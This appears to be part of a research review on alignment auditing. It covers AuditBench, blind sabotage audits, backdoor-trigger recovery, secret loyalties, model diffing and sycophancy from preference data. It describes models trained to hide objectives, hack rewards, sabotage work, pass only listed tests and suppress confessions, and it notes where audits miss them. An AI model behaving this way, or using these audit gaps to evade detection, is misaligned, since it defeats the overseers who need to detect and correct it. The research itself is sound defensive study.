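All these tests assume that there are particular examples to find. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) examines a behaviour for which this seems to be false. The paper measures how often a model switches from a correct answer to a wrong one on factual questions when the user objects. For OLMo 3 7B, the rate rose from 12% to 32% during preference training, which teaches the model to favour the chosen response over the rejected one in each example.

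Of the roughly 260,000 pairs, only 11 involved a user correcting a fact, and none showed the model giving in wrongly. But in about half of the pairs, a large model had written the chosen response and a small model the rejected one, and the large model gave in to users 22.5 times as often as the small one. A model trained on only these pairs gave in 35% of the time. Swapping the chosen and rejected responses lowered the rate to 0.6%.

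Blank and colleagues tried to filter out the cause of the sycophancy with an attribution method that compares internal states. In earlier work, removing the method's 30,000 top-ranked pairs had eliminated 63% of a different unwanted behaviour. Here, removing 60,000 made no useful difference. That alone doesn't prove the ranking was poor, because 200,000 pairs remained, and 75,000 randomly chosen pairs were enough to produce the full effect. In a more convincing experiment, they used a second method to select the 25,000 pairs that should promote sycophancy most, and trained models on those alone. These models were at most 3 percentage points more sycophantic than models trained on random pairs, and no more sycophantic with OLMo's original training settings.

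Comparing the two models that wrote the responses would reveal the cause, which a search of this data for examples to delete would miss. The study covers only models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and one measure of sycophancy, but it shows that a method can fail to find responsible examples because no small set of them exists.

### Controls for a sound test

Before comparing methods, researchers should check that the test can detect the planted behaviour. An early version of BehaviorTrace recorded only the first 65,536 of the model's parameters, which cover about 43 entries in its vocabulary. The trigger was not among them, so that version's results could not be evidence for or against any method. It also helps to calculate the chance level and the best possible score in advance, separately for any period or group that contains all the planted examples.

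Several further controls address the side effects:

- **Rankings that ignore the behaviour.** A method should beat rankings by gradient size, loss, length, fluency and word overlap, as well as a random one. In the science-question experiment, gradient size scored an AUPRC of 0.115 and a random ranking 0.105, so size can't explain TracIn's 0.872.
- **The wrong target.** The score should collapse when the query no longer shows the planted behaviour. TracIn's fell to 0.061 when Li and colleagues kept the trigger but asked about the correct answer. Representation similarity scored 0.492 either way, because it looked only at the prompt.
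- **Look-alikes.** The training data should include harmless examples that share the trigger, topic or format of the planted ones.
- **Group removal.** Researchers should remove the top-ranked examples together, retrain, and compare the result with removing the same number at random. Near-duplicates should go as a group.
- **Repeated runs.** Both the original training and the retraining need several random seeds, and any test on generated text needs several sets of responses.

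Repetition takes the most compute of these, especially for single examples. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025), the predicted and actual effects of removing one example were almost uncorrelated until the researchers averaged over many seeds. *LoRIF* (2026) tested the removal of just 50 examples, one at a time, from the training data of GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. This took 2,550 training runs, because each of the 50 seeds needed one model trained on all the data and 50 models trained with one example missing.

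## Can auditors find behaviours planted in a language model?

Before releasing its model Claude Opus 4, Anthropic carried out an alignment audit of it, looking for flattery and hidden goals, among other things. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* points out that it is hard to know whether an audit has missed something. To measure how much auditors miss, one team can train a known behaviour into a model and challenge another team to find it.

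Auditors have found many planted behaviours this way, but their success depends heavily on how the other team planted them. Few of these tests measure how often an auditor would report a planted behaviour in a model that has none.

### A game that people can play only once

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) ran an early auditing game of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Their model's hidden objective was reward hacking, or exploiting errors in the scores that guide training instead of doing what users want. They trained the model on documents describing this behaviour and also trained it to conceal its objective.

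In AuditBench's appendix, Sheshadri and colleagues give an example of how documents can do this. It outlines a fictional study of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. The study finds that reward models favour things users dislike, such as chocolate in recipes where it doesn't belong, and give very low scores to answers that blame a behaviour on flaws in training. A model that has absorbed these claims and learned to seek high scores might add the chocolate and then make up another reason for it.

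Four teams of people investigated Marks and colleagues' model without knowing its hidden objective, and three found it. Sheshadri and colleagues contrast this with another 2025 game, in which the models deliberately underperformed on tests and auditors could not identify them with black-box access alone.

People can't replay a game once they know the answer, and four teams are too few to compare tools. In 2025, Anthropic therefore gave the same game to an investigator agent, a language model that runs an audit by itself. The agent could chat with the model it was auditing, analyse that model's training data and use interpretability tools. It won only 13% of the time and tended to fixate on early hypotheses. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the win rate to 42%. Interpretability tools and searching the training data by meaning were key to winning, but an outside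 auditor may not have access to either. Anthropic used this game to develop the agent, so the results may be better than they would be on a new game.

A second Anthropic agent holds hundreds of conversations with a model in parallel. It found seven of ten planted behaviours, but it also produced many suspicious-looking transcripts that a person had to review.

### How AuditBench plants its behaviours

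Testing tools on one model with one hidden objective can't show which tools work in general, so AuditBench, which Sheshadri and colleagues released in February 2026, has 56 models. The researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, to play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4 with one of 14 behaviours. One version gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaves normally with everyone else. Another responds to impossible programming problems by writing code that handles only the listed test cases and presenting it as a complete solution.

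Each behaviour was planted in two ways. In transcript distillation, the model trained on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones. In synthetic document fine-tuning, it trained on 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which researchers had observed the behaviour in PRISM-4.

Many of the resulting models described their planted behaviour when asked. Sheshadri and colleagues reported in March 2026 that models trained on documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts, and those trained on transcripts on about 9%. To make the audits harder, the researchers used another model to provoke confessions, then rewrote the answers to remove them. They trained one copy of each model to imitate the rewritten answers (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT) and another with KTO, which also penalises the original confessions and suppresses them more effectively. The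 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of suppressing confessions gave 56 models.

The manipulation check used an automated pipeline to run each model through 50 scenarios designed to bring out its behaviour, and a language model scored the responses. All 56 models passed, but as the first section noted, six of 13 Qwen versions failed the stricter check by Kane and colleagues. One of the six was the version with a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, so the Llama version of that behaviour may be weak too.

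Planting the behaviours also made some models continue past the end of their answer and write the user's next message. An automated scan of 11,060 audit transcripts found this fault, and nearly all the flagged transcripts came from KTO models. Without the scan, an auditor could have used the fault to tell these models from normal ones, although it was unrelated to the planted behaviour. The researchers traced it to a bug in the training data, where an average of 11.2% of the examples had a user's message in place of the assistant's answer. They corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated all the experiments. In the worst model, the share of responses with the fault fell from 66.3% to 0.6%.

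### The agent and its tools

The investigator agent in AuditBench runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It writes 25,000 tokens of investigation, then names ten candidates for the hidden behaviour. Another language model counts the run as a success if any of the ten matches. The researchers ran the agent 16 times for each model and each set of tools.

The agent can always chat with the model and set its system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. The researchers then added one of these tools at a time:

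| Tool | What it does |
|---|---|
| Prefilling | Forces the model's answer to begin with words that the agent chooses |
| User persona sampling | Has the model write the user's next message instead of an answer |
| Text completion | Has the model continue a piece of plain text, with no chat format |
| Scaffolded versions of these three | A helper model writes 20 or 100 varied inputs, runs them all and returns the results |
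| Petri transcripts | Gives the agent the 50 most suspicious conversations from Petri, an automated tester |
| Steering, two versions | Shifts the model's internal state towards honesty, or towards answers that begin like a confession |
| Sparse autoencoder | Lists the learned features that are active while the model reads general questions |
| Logit lens | Turns the internal state at a middle layer directly into word predictions |
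| Activation oracle | Uses a language model trained to describe internal states in words |

Steering adds an honesty vector v to the model's internal state. To get v, the researchers ran the model on an honest and a dishonest response and subtracted one internal state from the other. During the audit, the tool adds 0.75v to the state at layer 40 at every token. The logit lens takes the matrix that normally converts the last layer's state into a score for each word and applies it to the state at layer 50. A high score for "regulation" while the model is answering an unrelated question may be a clue to a planted behaviour.

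### Which tools helped

With chat alone, the agent found the planted behaviour in 35.5% of runs. It reliably found behaviours that show up in ordinary answers, such as flattery. Prefilling, user persona sampling and text completion made no real difference on their own, with success rates of 34.5% to 35.0%. Their scaffolded versions were the three best tools, at 58.0% for text completion, 53.2% for user persona sampling and 51.6% for prefilling.

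Almost all of the lead of the best tool, scaffolded text completion, comes from models trained on documents. It succeeded in 86.6% of runs on those with SFT and 82.6% on those with KTO. Its overall rate was 58.0%, so it must have averaged about 31% on models trained on transcripts. This difference makes sense, since a model that has just trained on 40,000 documents about its own behaviour may well produce more of them when it continues plain text.

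White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents with SFT. This includes honesty steering, which was 11 points worse than chat alone, so the other four white-box tools must have averaged about 51%. Activation oracles and confession-based steering did best, while sparse autoencoders and the logit lens added little. On models trained on transcripts with SFT, white-box tools made almost no difference, and the success rate was about 34% with or without them. On KTO models, they were 3.5 to 3.8 points worse than chat alone.

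The hardest targets combined transcripts with KTO. The average success rate on them was 22.2%. Nine of the 12 added tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points. This may be partly because the researchers tuned the tools on 12 models that were all trained with SFT, so the settings may suit those models better.

Finding a particular behaviour could depend on a single tool. The chat-only agent rarely found the favouritism towards Anthropic researchers, and no white-box tool helped. With scaffolded user persona sampling, the agent found it in 15 of 16 runs on the SFT version trained on documents and 14 of 16 on the SFT version trained on transcripts. This tool made the model write users' messages, and the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different AI companies.

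Several tools revealed another model's scepticism towards AI regulation. Among the models trained on documents with SFT, the agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder, 14 with an activation oracle and 15 with scaffolded prefilling.

Honesty steering did worst overall, at 22.3%, but a later result suggests that this version of the tool was the problem. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) gave the agent a different steering method and computed the honesty vector from new data. On the models trained on documents, the agent succeeded in about 83% to 91% of runs, compared with 42% to 44% without steering. Scaffolded text completion did about as well on the same models. The experiment didn't cover the harder models trained on transcripts.

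An auditing tool may also score poorly partly because planting the behaviour damaged the model's other abilities. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) studied 19 small models in which other researchers had used different training methods to plant harmless quirks. The logit lens worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. Wang and colleagues also planted three biases in medical reasoning, such as a tendency to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis in women. An investigator agent's success in uncovering these biases also varied with how well the models had kept their other abilities.

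### Why good evidence doesn't always help the agent

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the agent. They passed each tool's output to a language model, which had to name the behaviour from that output alone. In a separate test, a language model that already knew the behaviour judged whether the output contained strong evidence of it. Some tools did well on these tests but didn't help the agent, a mismatch the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap. They give three explanations for it.

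One problem is that the agent doesn't use the tools enough. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never tried it. The agent also used prefilling badly, often forcing the model to begin its reply with words it would probably have produced anyway. Scaffolding helps because the helper model does this work automatically.

Tools can also distract the agent with misleading results. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model only about a third as often as the chat-only agent did. In half of these runs, the agent used its questions to test ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, which the chat-only agent almost never raised. The success rate fell to 30.9%, although the effect varied between behaviours. With Petri, the agent found the tendency to agree with users' mistakes in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for chat alone, but it found the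 concern for animal welfare in only 37, compared with 60. Honesty steering had a similar effect, because steered models often claimed to have faults they didn't have, and the agent spent its time investigating them.

The agent may also see the right evidence and draw the wrong conclusion. For the model that writes code only for the listed test cases, the sparse autoencoder returned features about the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code. For a model that becomes increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation, Petri's summaries described the growing enthusiasm, but the agent mistook it for sycophancy.

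AuditBench therefore tests the tool and the agent together, much like the user studies with saliency maps, so a low score doesn't show that a tool's output lacks the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap to narrow as agents become more capable, and much stronger models than Claude Haiku 4.5 are now available.

### Ten guesses

AuditBench's scoring is more generous than requiring a single verdict would be. It counts a run with nine wrong guesses and one right one as a success, but a developer who received those ten guesses about a real model would have to check them all.

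Some guesses may also succeed without any evidence. If an agent always named ten well-known chatbot faults, it might happen to cover three of the 14 behaviours, such as flattery, agreeing with users' mistakes and self-promotion. It would then score 21% without interacting with the models, about the same as the average on the hardest group. Lucky guessing can't explain the 60 successes out of 64 on animal welfare, because an agent is unlikely to name that behaviour by default. A negative control, such as scoring guesses from an agent with no access to the model, would show how much lucky guessing affects the results.

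The success rates also cover only models with a planted behaviour, so they measure sensitivity but not the false alarm rate. The agent has to end with ten guesses and can't report that it found nothing, so it would presumably name ten faults in a clean model too.

### Blind audits with clean models

In January 2026, Anthropic researchers ran a blind audit that included clean models, described in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026). They trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage the company's own work, for example by deleting data or breaking code. They didn't train these models to hide the sabotage. Two other models had no sabotage training. The researchers ran Petri on all five with the settings they use before a real release, which produced about 2,100 conversations per audit. Sam Bowman, one of the researchers, then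 had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs.

Bowman got all five right. He put the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model. The benign models still raised some suspicion. One of them had given a clearly false report while monitoring other AI systems.

The automated agent did much worse without Bowman. Its summary report and average scores exposed only the most destructive saboteur, although it had usually flagged the sabotage correctly in individual conversations. Averaging hid the few high scores. If 20 of 2,100 conversations score 10 for sabotage instead of 2, the average rises by less than 0.1, which is easy to miss when the benign models also misbehave in various ways. Bowman found the evidence by reading the conversations with the highest scores.

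Five models are too few to estimate error rates. An auditor who wrongly flags half of all clean models would still clear both clean models in this test a quarter of the time. The comparison was harder than usual in one way, because the benign models misbehaved more than Anthropic's released Claude models. Average scores alone would have distinguished all three saboteurs from a released model. The comparison was easier in other ways, since the saboteurs sometimes stated their aim openly. Bowman missed one such statement. When a prompt had one model write as the user, beginning with "The next time I'm deployed", the model continued with a plan to sabotage Anthropic.

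Another study that included clean models had no false alarms but almost no detections. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) planted a secret loyalty in Qwen models of up to 32 billion parameters. Auditors first knew only that the model had a hidden objective, then also that it was a loyalty, and then also when it became active. At all three levels, five black-box techniques failed to find the loyalty in any of the trained models. The paper concludes that these audits fail unless the auditor knows whom the model favours. After the researchers checked the results by hand, the techniques also had no false alarms at any level on three Qwen models without the planted loyalty, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because the techniques rarely report anything.

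### Testing how easily a model learns a behaviour

Kane and colleagues developed a tool for auditors who suspect a particular behaviour but don't know what sets it off. They fine-tune the model on obvious examples of the behaviour while allowing only a small share p of the trainable parameters to change. If the model already has the behaviour in some hidden form, it should need less training to show it openly. The measure is

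R = e(p) / e(1)

where e(p) is how strongly the model shows the behaviour after this limited training, and e(1) is the same after training with all the parameters.

The researchers tested this on five pairs of models. One model in each pair misbehaved only when its system prompt indicated that nobody would review its answers. The other was trained on the same prompts but always with good answers, which makes it a much better control than the original model. Ten prompting attacks, including prefilling and user personas, produced the bad behaviour about equally often in both. When the researchers trained 5% of the parameters on 450 examples, the model with the hidden behaviour learned it faster than its control in all five pairs.

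A real auditor wouldn't have such a control, so Kane and colleagues also trained each of the five corrupted models on examples of all five behaviours. Four of the models learned their own planted behaviour far more readily than the other four behaviours. The exception was the model that leaves long tasks unfinished, perhaps because that behaviour is harder to learn from a few examples.

The tool also separated the seven AuditBench models that had passed the stricter manipulation check from the original Qwen3-14B. Here the examples were only related to the planted behaviour. For the model that is sceptical of AI regulation, they were arguments for releasing advanced AI quickly. But the original Qwen hadn't gone through AuditBench's training, so some of the difference could come from that training in general. Testing each model on examples meant for the other six would show how much of it does.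 Kane and colleagues didn't establish how often their method misses a behaviour or raises a false alarm. An auditor also has to think of a behaviour before using the method to test for it.

### Recovering a hidden trigger

If the planted behaviour is a backdoor, an auditor may also want to know the trigger. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, built about 800 models with backdoors to test whether an auditor can find the trigger from the model alone. The auditor has the model's weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no training data or clean model for comparison and doesn't know whether the model has a backdoor. The models range from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Poisoned examples made up 10% of the training data for most models, and 1% or 5% for the rest.

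The backdoors cover four behaviours: answering harmful requests, labelling unsafe requests as safe, turning negative in tone, and speaking badly of one particular person. Most of the triggers are words or phrases, but some are a writing style or a mention of the person. For every setup, the researchers also trained a clean model on the same data without the poison.

The most successful method was a plain search. The researchers took about 24,000 random tokens, added the real trigger, inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts and ranked the candidates by how often the unwanted behaviour followed. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17. In one 8-billion-parameter model, the trigger led to harmful answers 97% of the time. No candidate stood out in the matched clean models.

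The researchers put the trigger on the list themselves, so these results show that an auditor can recognise a trigger among the candidates, which is easier than finding one. A search that tried every token in the vocabulary one at a time would include a one-word trigger, but not a phrase of several words.

Some of the failures may not be due to the method, because the backdoors worked better in some models than in others. Even the strongest attempt to plant a negative tone worked only 5% of the time in the 7-billion-parameter model and 8% in the largest one.

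Three methods that use gradients to construct an input step by step never recovered the trigger. They instead found jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model do what it would normally refuse, whether or not it has a backdoor. The plain search also had such false detections. In one model with a backdoor for harmful answers, the typical random token produced them 53% of the time. In another, 97% of random tokens made the model label unsafe requests as safe, so the trigger's first-place ranking there is uninformative. Elsewhere, jailbreaks pushed the real trigger down to 23rd and 345th place. Hughes and colleagues note that a model this easy to jailbreak is suspicious in itself, and an auditor could reject it without knowing the trigger.

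To separate triggers from jailbreaks, they measured how each candidate affects the link between the model's input and its parameters. Let B be the strength of the model's internal signal for refusing, x the input and θ the parameters. The matrix ∂²B/∂θ∂x describes how a small change in the input alters the effect of the parameters on B, and σ₁ is its largest singular value, a measure of its size. Each candidate c gets the score

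ρ(c) = σ₁(with c) / σ₁(without c)

A trigger should bypass the refusal mechanism and make ρ small. Keeping only candidates with ρ of at most 0.80 removed most of the jailbreaks and kept nearly all the planted triggers.

I want to see this repeated on new models. The paper's description of the method sets the limit at 0.70, and the looser limit of 0.80 appears only with the results. If the researchers chose 0.80 after seeing the data, the separation will look cleaner than it is. Each plotted point for the triggers also averages several attacks at one model size.

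A rough match can also be misleading. One backdoor was designed to be triggered by various names for Joe Biden, but in an 8-billion-parameter model, names of other US presidents triggered it up to 97% of the time. An auditor who found one of those names would have good evidence of a backdoor but the wrong idea of what the attacker had planted. Hughes and colleagues expect the most dangerous triggers to depend on the model recognising its situation, which no list of words would cover.

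## Are planted behaviours easier to find than natural ones?

Researchers usually plant a behaviour by fine-tuning an already trained model on data that is almost entirely about that behaviour. This can leave traces in the model that ordinary training wouldn't. A tool that detects these traces will do well on model organisms, the models with planted behaviours, but may miss the same behaviour in a model that developed it by accident.

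### Traces in unrelated text

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found these traces in almost all of the 33 model organisms they tested. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six showed emergent misalignment, and six hid a secret word in a guessing game. The last had acquired a preference for cats after training only on sequences of numbers.

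The Activation Difference Lens is a form of model diffing. It needs the fine-tuned model and the original, but not the training data.

1. Run both models on 10,000 passages of ordinary text that has nothing to do with the fine-tuning.
2. At each of the first five tokens, take each model's internal state h at the middle layer and subtract: δ = h(fine-tuned) − h(original).
3. Average δ over all the passages, separately for each of the five positions. Effects that depend on a particular passage largely cancel out, which leaves what fine-tuning changed everywhere.
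4. Turn the average into words, either with the logit lens or with a method called Patchscope. Patchscope inserts the average into a prompt that gets the model to repeat words, and records which words the model produces.
5. Steer the fine-tuned model with the average while it answers 20 everyday requests, as strongly as possible without making the answers incoherent.

Depending on the base model and the kind of planted behaviour, 20% to 80% of the top 20 words from Patchscope were related to the training data. For a model trained on false facts about baking, these words included "Culinary". When the researchers steered this model and asked it for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it started writing about a method for baking cakes.

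Minder and colleagues then gave these results to an investigator agent running on GPT-5. The agent could also send a limited number of prompts to both models. A grader scored the agent's description of the training from 1 to 5.

| Agent | Grade of at least 2 | Grade of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|
| With the tool's results, no prompts | 82% | 24% |
| With the tool's results, 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |
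| Without the tool, 50 prompts | 39% | 1% |

A grade of 2 is easy to earn. For the baking model, the agent only had to name baking as the topic. The paper also reports that the tool made the agent over 30 times better at finding specific details. That figure depends on the 1% in the last row, which can't be a share of 33 models because a single model would be 3%. The tool's advantage is large whether or not the 1% is correct.

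### Why the traces are so clear

Minder and colleagues treat this success as a warning about the test models, which they suspect are overfitted. If every training example is about cake, the model can lower its loss by becoming biased towards cake whatever the input.

To test this, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's internal state that lies along the average difference with the corresponding part from the original model. On the fine-tuning data, this raised the loss in all three base models they tried, so the constant difference had been helping there. On ordinary text, the replacement lowered the loss in two of the three, so the difference had been hurting performance. In the third, Gemma 3 1B, fine-tuning had changed the internal states so much that replacing almost any part of them made the model worse.

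The traces were also strong enough to detect alongside the effects of other training. For five sets of false facts, the researchers compared the fine-tuned model with a version from before its chat training, so the difference included the effects of both chat training and fine-tuning. The agent did about as well as before.

They compared three models before and after ordinary chat training alone and found no clear trace of it, apart from seven Chinese phrases of doubtful relevance in one model. Three models that another team had fine-tuned on biomedical, food and satellite images showed only faint traces of that training.

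This supports the idea that the traces come from narrow data. It is weaker evidence about natural behaviours, because chat training has no single topic for the tool to identify. A model might learn a specific unwanted behaviour during chat training, and this experiment doesn't show whether the tool would find it.

As a remedy, Minder and colleagues propose diluting the fine-tuning data with unrelated text. They kept the number of synthetic documents at 40,000 and added up to 80,000 passages of web text. Even one passage for every ten documents made the traces much weaker. With equal amounts of each, the agent's average grade never rose above 2. But the models also learned the false facts less well, especially Llama 3.2 1B, whose traces fell to the baseline at the lowest level of dilution. The traces may therefore have become less readable partly because the planted behaviour was weaker.

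### The same quirk, planted in seven ways

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) held the strength of the behaviour roughly constant while changing how they planted it, to separate those two effects. They trained 61 models with about a billion parameters each, built on OLMo 2 or Gemma 3. Each model had one of three harmless quirks: believing eight false facts about baking, favouring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in discussions of the military.

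Six of the seven training methods added the quirk to a finished model. These used transcripts, synthetic documents or a form of preference training called direct preference optimisation (DPO), each with and without an equal amount of unrelated data.

The seventh method, integrated DPO, is meant to be more realistic. OLMo's developers have published its training data, so the researchers could repeat its original preference training with the quirk added to the data. They altered or added less than 2.5% of the about 378,000 preference pairs. The resulting model approximates one that picked up the quirk during ordinary training.

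For each quirk, the researchers adjusted the learning rate and the amount of data until all versions showed it about equally often on prompts where it could appear. The rates were roughly 30% for the baking facts, 12% for Italian food and 75% for submarines. Most versions were within 6 percentage points of the integrated one. Sheshadri and colleagues had also found that success depended on how a model was trained, but AuditBench does not match its models in this way.

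Even at matched strength, the training method made a large difference to how hard the quirks were to read. With activation oracles and steering, the integrated version was the hardest or second hardest to read for nearly every quirk. With the logit lens, the one clear exception was the preference for Italian food. The other methods had no consistent order, and the order sometimes changed with the base model.

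The integrated version's scores may be low because its preference training also taught it many other things. A comparison with the model from before that stage would then include all of those changes, and the quirk would be a small part of them.

The source of the training data also affected how easy the submarine quirk was to find. The researchers first trained models on examples adapted from existing data sets, then trained new models on examples that a language model had written from scratch. The new models showed the quirk just as often, but it was generally harder to find in them, most clearly with steering and the logit lens.

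Shuffling the order of the training data changed little, which suggests that the differences between methods are not just noise. But the researchers checked this only for the baking quirk, which the tools rarely detected, so the scores had little room to vary.

### Students that are harder to read than their teachers

Distillation, in which a "student" model trains on the responses of a "teacher", reduced readability the most. Szablewski and colleagues trained 96 students, always using a different base model from the teacher's. They did this to guard against subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from data that seem unrelated to it, as the cat-loving model did.

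Activation oracles identified the quirk 16.3% of the time in students of the trained models, compared with 41.1% in models trained directly, even though both groups showed the quirks about equally often. Among the students, the rate was 28.9% when the teacher had learned from transcripts, 21.7% when it had learned from synthetic documents, and 5.6% when it had learned through DPO.

The researchers suggest that unnatural training text makes ordinary model organisms easier to interpret. A student model learns the quirk only from its teacher's normal answers, so it never trains on that text.

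This result also casts some doubt on the idea that a behaviour is easy to find because it was added to a finished model. The students acquired their quirks this way, by training on transcripts. Yet students of teachers trained with add-on DPO scored only 6.0%, below the 10.8% for models with integrated DPO. The style of the training text may therefore matter more than the stage at which the model is trained on it.

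The tools also did better when the auditor had a reference model for comparison, in cases where scores were high enough to compare. For the preference for Italian food, activation oracles' scores varied widely across training methods with a reference model, but were about the same for all methods without one. Differences in readability between model organisms may therefore matter less to an auditor who has only the final model.

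These results all come from very small models with harmless quirks. Szablewski and colleagues say that such models are probably too small for more sophisticated behaviours. They changed only the preference-training stage, and they expect quirks from earlier stages to be even harder to detect.

### Does dilution hide a behaviour?

The two studies disagree about the effect of diluting the training data with unrelated data. Minder and colleagues found that dilution reliably weakened the traces. Szablewski and colleagues used activation oracles to compare eight pairs of OLMo models. Dilution clearly lowered the score in two pairs, clearly raised it in two, and made little difference in four.

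The most obvious explanation is that the behaviours differed in strength. Minder and colleagues' diluted models had partly failed to learn the false facts, while Szablewski and colleagues tuned theirs to show the quirk as often as the undiluted ones. Changes that restore the behaviour may also restore the trace. Strength can't be the whole explanation, though, because in two of Minder and colleagues' three base models the traces faded much more than the false beliefs did.

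The studies also used different tools. The mixed results come from activation oracles, which Minder and colleagues didn't use. With the logit lens, which both teams used, Szablewski and colleagues also found that diluted models tended to score lower, although many scores were too close to noise to compare.

The text used for the measurements could also matter. Minder and colleagues mixed web text into the training data, then looked for traces in similar general text. Training on web text might teach a model to process such text as it did before, which would remove the trace from that text but not from conversations. Szablewski and colleagues took their activation differences from conversations. Measuring the same diluted models on both kinds of text would test this explanation.

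The dilution in the later study may have been weaker than it looks. About 36% of the conversation data set used for mixing consisted of duplicates, so the added data was less varied than its size suggests.

Dilution can also introduce detectable changes. When Wang and colleagues planted their medical biases, the Activation Difference Lens found almost no trace of them even without dilution. Adding general chat data made the models' written reasoning easier to tell apart from the original model's in all six comparisons. With one chat data set, for example, 11.1% of the reasoning used bullet lists, compared with 1.5% for the original model. Wang and colleagues therefore advise against mixing in chat data without another reason to do so.

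They prefer to average the fine-tuned model's weights with the original's:

W = (1 − q) W(original) + q W(fine-tuned)

In one model with an age bias, setting q to 0.8 left the bias about as strong as before, and lowering q restored much of the medical accuracy lost in fine-tuning. But a bias isn't always harder to detect in a model closer to the original. The Jacobian lens, a refinement of the logit lens, showed more of the racial bias in models that had kept more medical knowledge, but less of the gender bias in models that had kept more of their chat quality.

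### A more sensitive way to compare two models

A trace that one tool misses may still be there for another. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare the two models' outputs instead of their internal states. Before choosing a token, a language model gives every token v in its vocabulary a score called a logit. For a text x, the method computes

Δᵥ(x) = logitᵥ(fine-tuned, x) − logitᵥ(original, x)

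It does this at the first 30 positions of about 1,000 ordinary texts and lists the 100 tokens whose logits rose most at each position. It then ranks tokens by how often they appear in these lists.

This can pick up changes that are too small to affect what the model writes. Suppose fine-tuning raises the probability of "chocolate" in an article about tax from one in a million to one in 100,000. The model will still almost never write the word there, but the word's logit has risen by about 2.3 relative to the others, which may be one of the largest increases in the vocabulary.

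Diff Mining found more relevant tokens than the earlier Activation Difference Lens at every level of dilution, from no added text to twice as much added text as fine-tuning data. An agent given Diff Mining's tokens also scored higher at every level. So dilution had weakened the traces without removing them, and the Activation Difference Lens failed on diluted models partly because of its own limits. Some of the same researchers developed both methods.

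Kocher and colleagues also tried the method on a copy of the model from the 2025 auditing game, which had learned 52 false claims about what reward models prefer. The top tokens included "Kotlin", "chocolate" and the names of several chemical elements, which all point to specific claims. They report finding tokens related to at least a third of the 52 claims. Changing the texts helped them find others. Spanish texts, for instance, produced colour words, which relate to a claim about answers in Spanish.

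Finding a token related to a behaviour falls well short of discovering the behaviour, however. The paper matches "math" to a claim that reward models give higher scores to answers that reassure users that maths can be difficult, and "Tech" to one about urging users to follow technological progress. Few auditors could work out those claims from the tokens. With 52 claims on varied subjects, some matches could also arise by chance. Running the method on a model fine-tuned on unrelated data and counting the matches would show how many.

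### Behaviours that nobody planted

None of these comparisons includes a natural unwanted behaviour. *Would this change your answer?* comes closest, because it looked for odd behaviour in existing models. It ran each model 30 times on thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations. An investigator agent then picked out surprising responses and edited the prompts to find the cause.

In one example, Google's Gemma 3 27B misread a short piece of code. The function randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but in 26 of 30 answers the model gave the top of the range as about 10. The function's inputs were named "max" and "min". When the agent renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 answers.

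The researchers used such experiments to test interpretability tools. A second agent read the conversation and estimated how likely a given edit was to change the behaviour. It used either the text alone or one of three tools: an activation oracle, a sparse autoencoder, or a natural-language autoencoder, which describes internal states in free text. The table shows the AUC (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) on 1,294 edits for Gemma.

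| Information available | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any of the agents, and two of the tools made Gemini clearly worse. The results were similar when the researchers used a smaller target model or allowed more tool calls.

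The paper suggests that such tools help more with planted behaviours because narrow fine-tuning makes a concept active where nothing in the prompt accounts for it, which gives an auditor a clue. A natural behaviour often has its cause in the prompt, such as the names "max" and "min", so the tool mostly repeats what the auditor can already read. The auditor still needs to know whether that part of the prompt causes the behaviour, and the natural-language autoencoder stated the causal link in only 3 of 479 cases where the edit did change the behaviour.

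This is the best evidence that success on planted behaviours may not carry over to natural ones, but the task changed along with the type of behaviour. An auditor looking for a planted quirk has to discover an unknown behaviour, whereas the agent here already knew the behaviour and had to judge a proposed cause. The agent also couldn't steer the model or compare it with an earlier version. Running the same prediction task on planted behaviours would show how much of the difference comes from the task.

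The paper also re-examines four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a real model's odd behaviour. In one, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because of faulty fine-tuning data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the responses in the original language. So an interpretability tool can point to a data fault that nobody planted. But when the researchers described the behaviour to two language models without giving the cause, the cause was among one model's first three guesses in 10 of 10 attempts and among the other's in 6 of 10. An auditor might therefore have thought of it without the tool.

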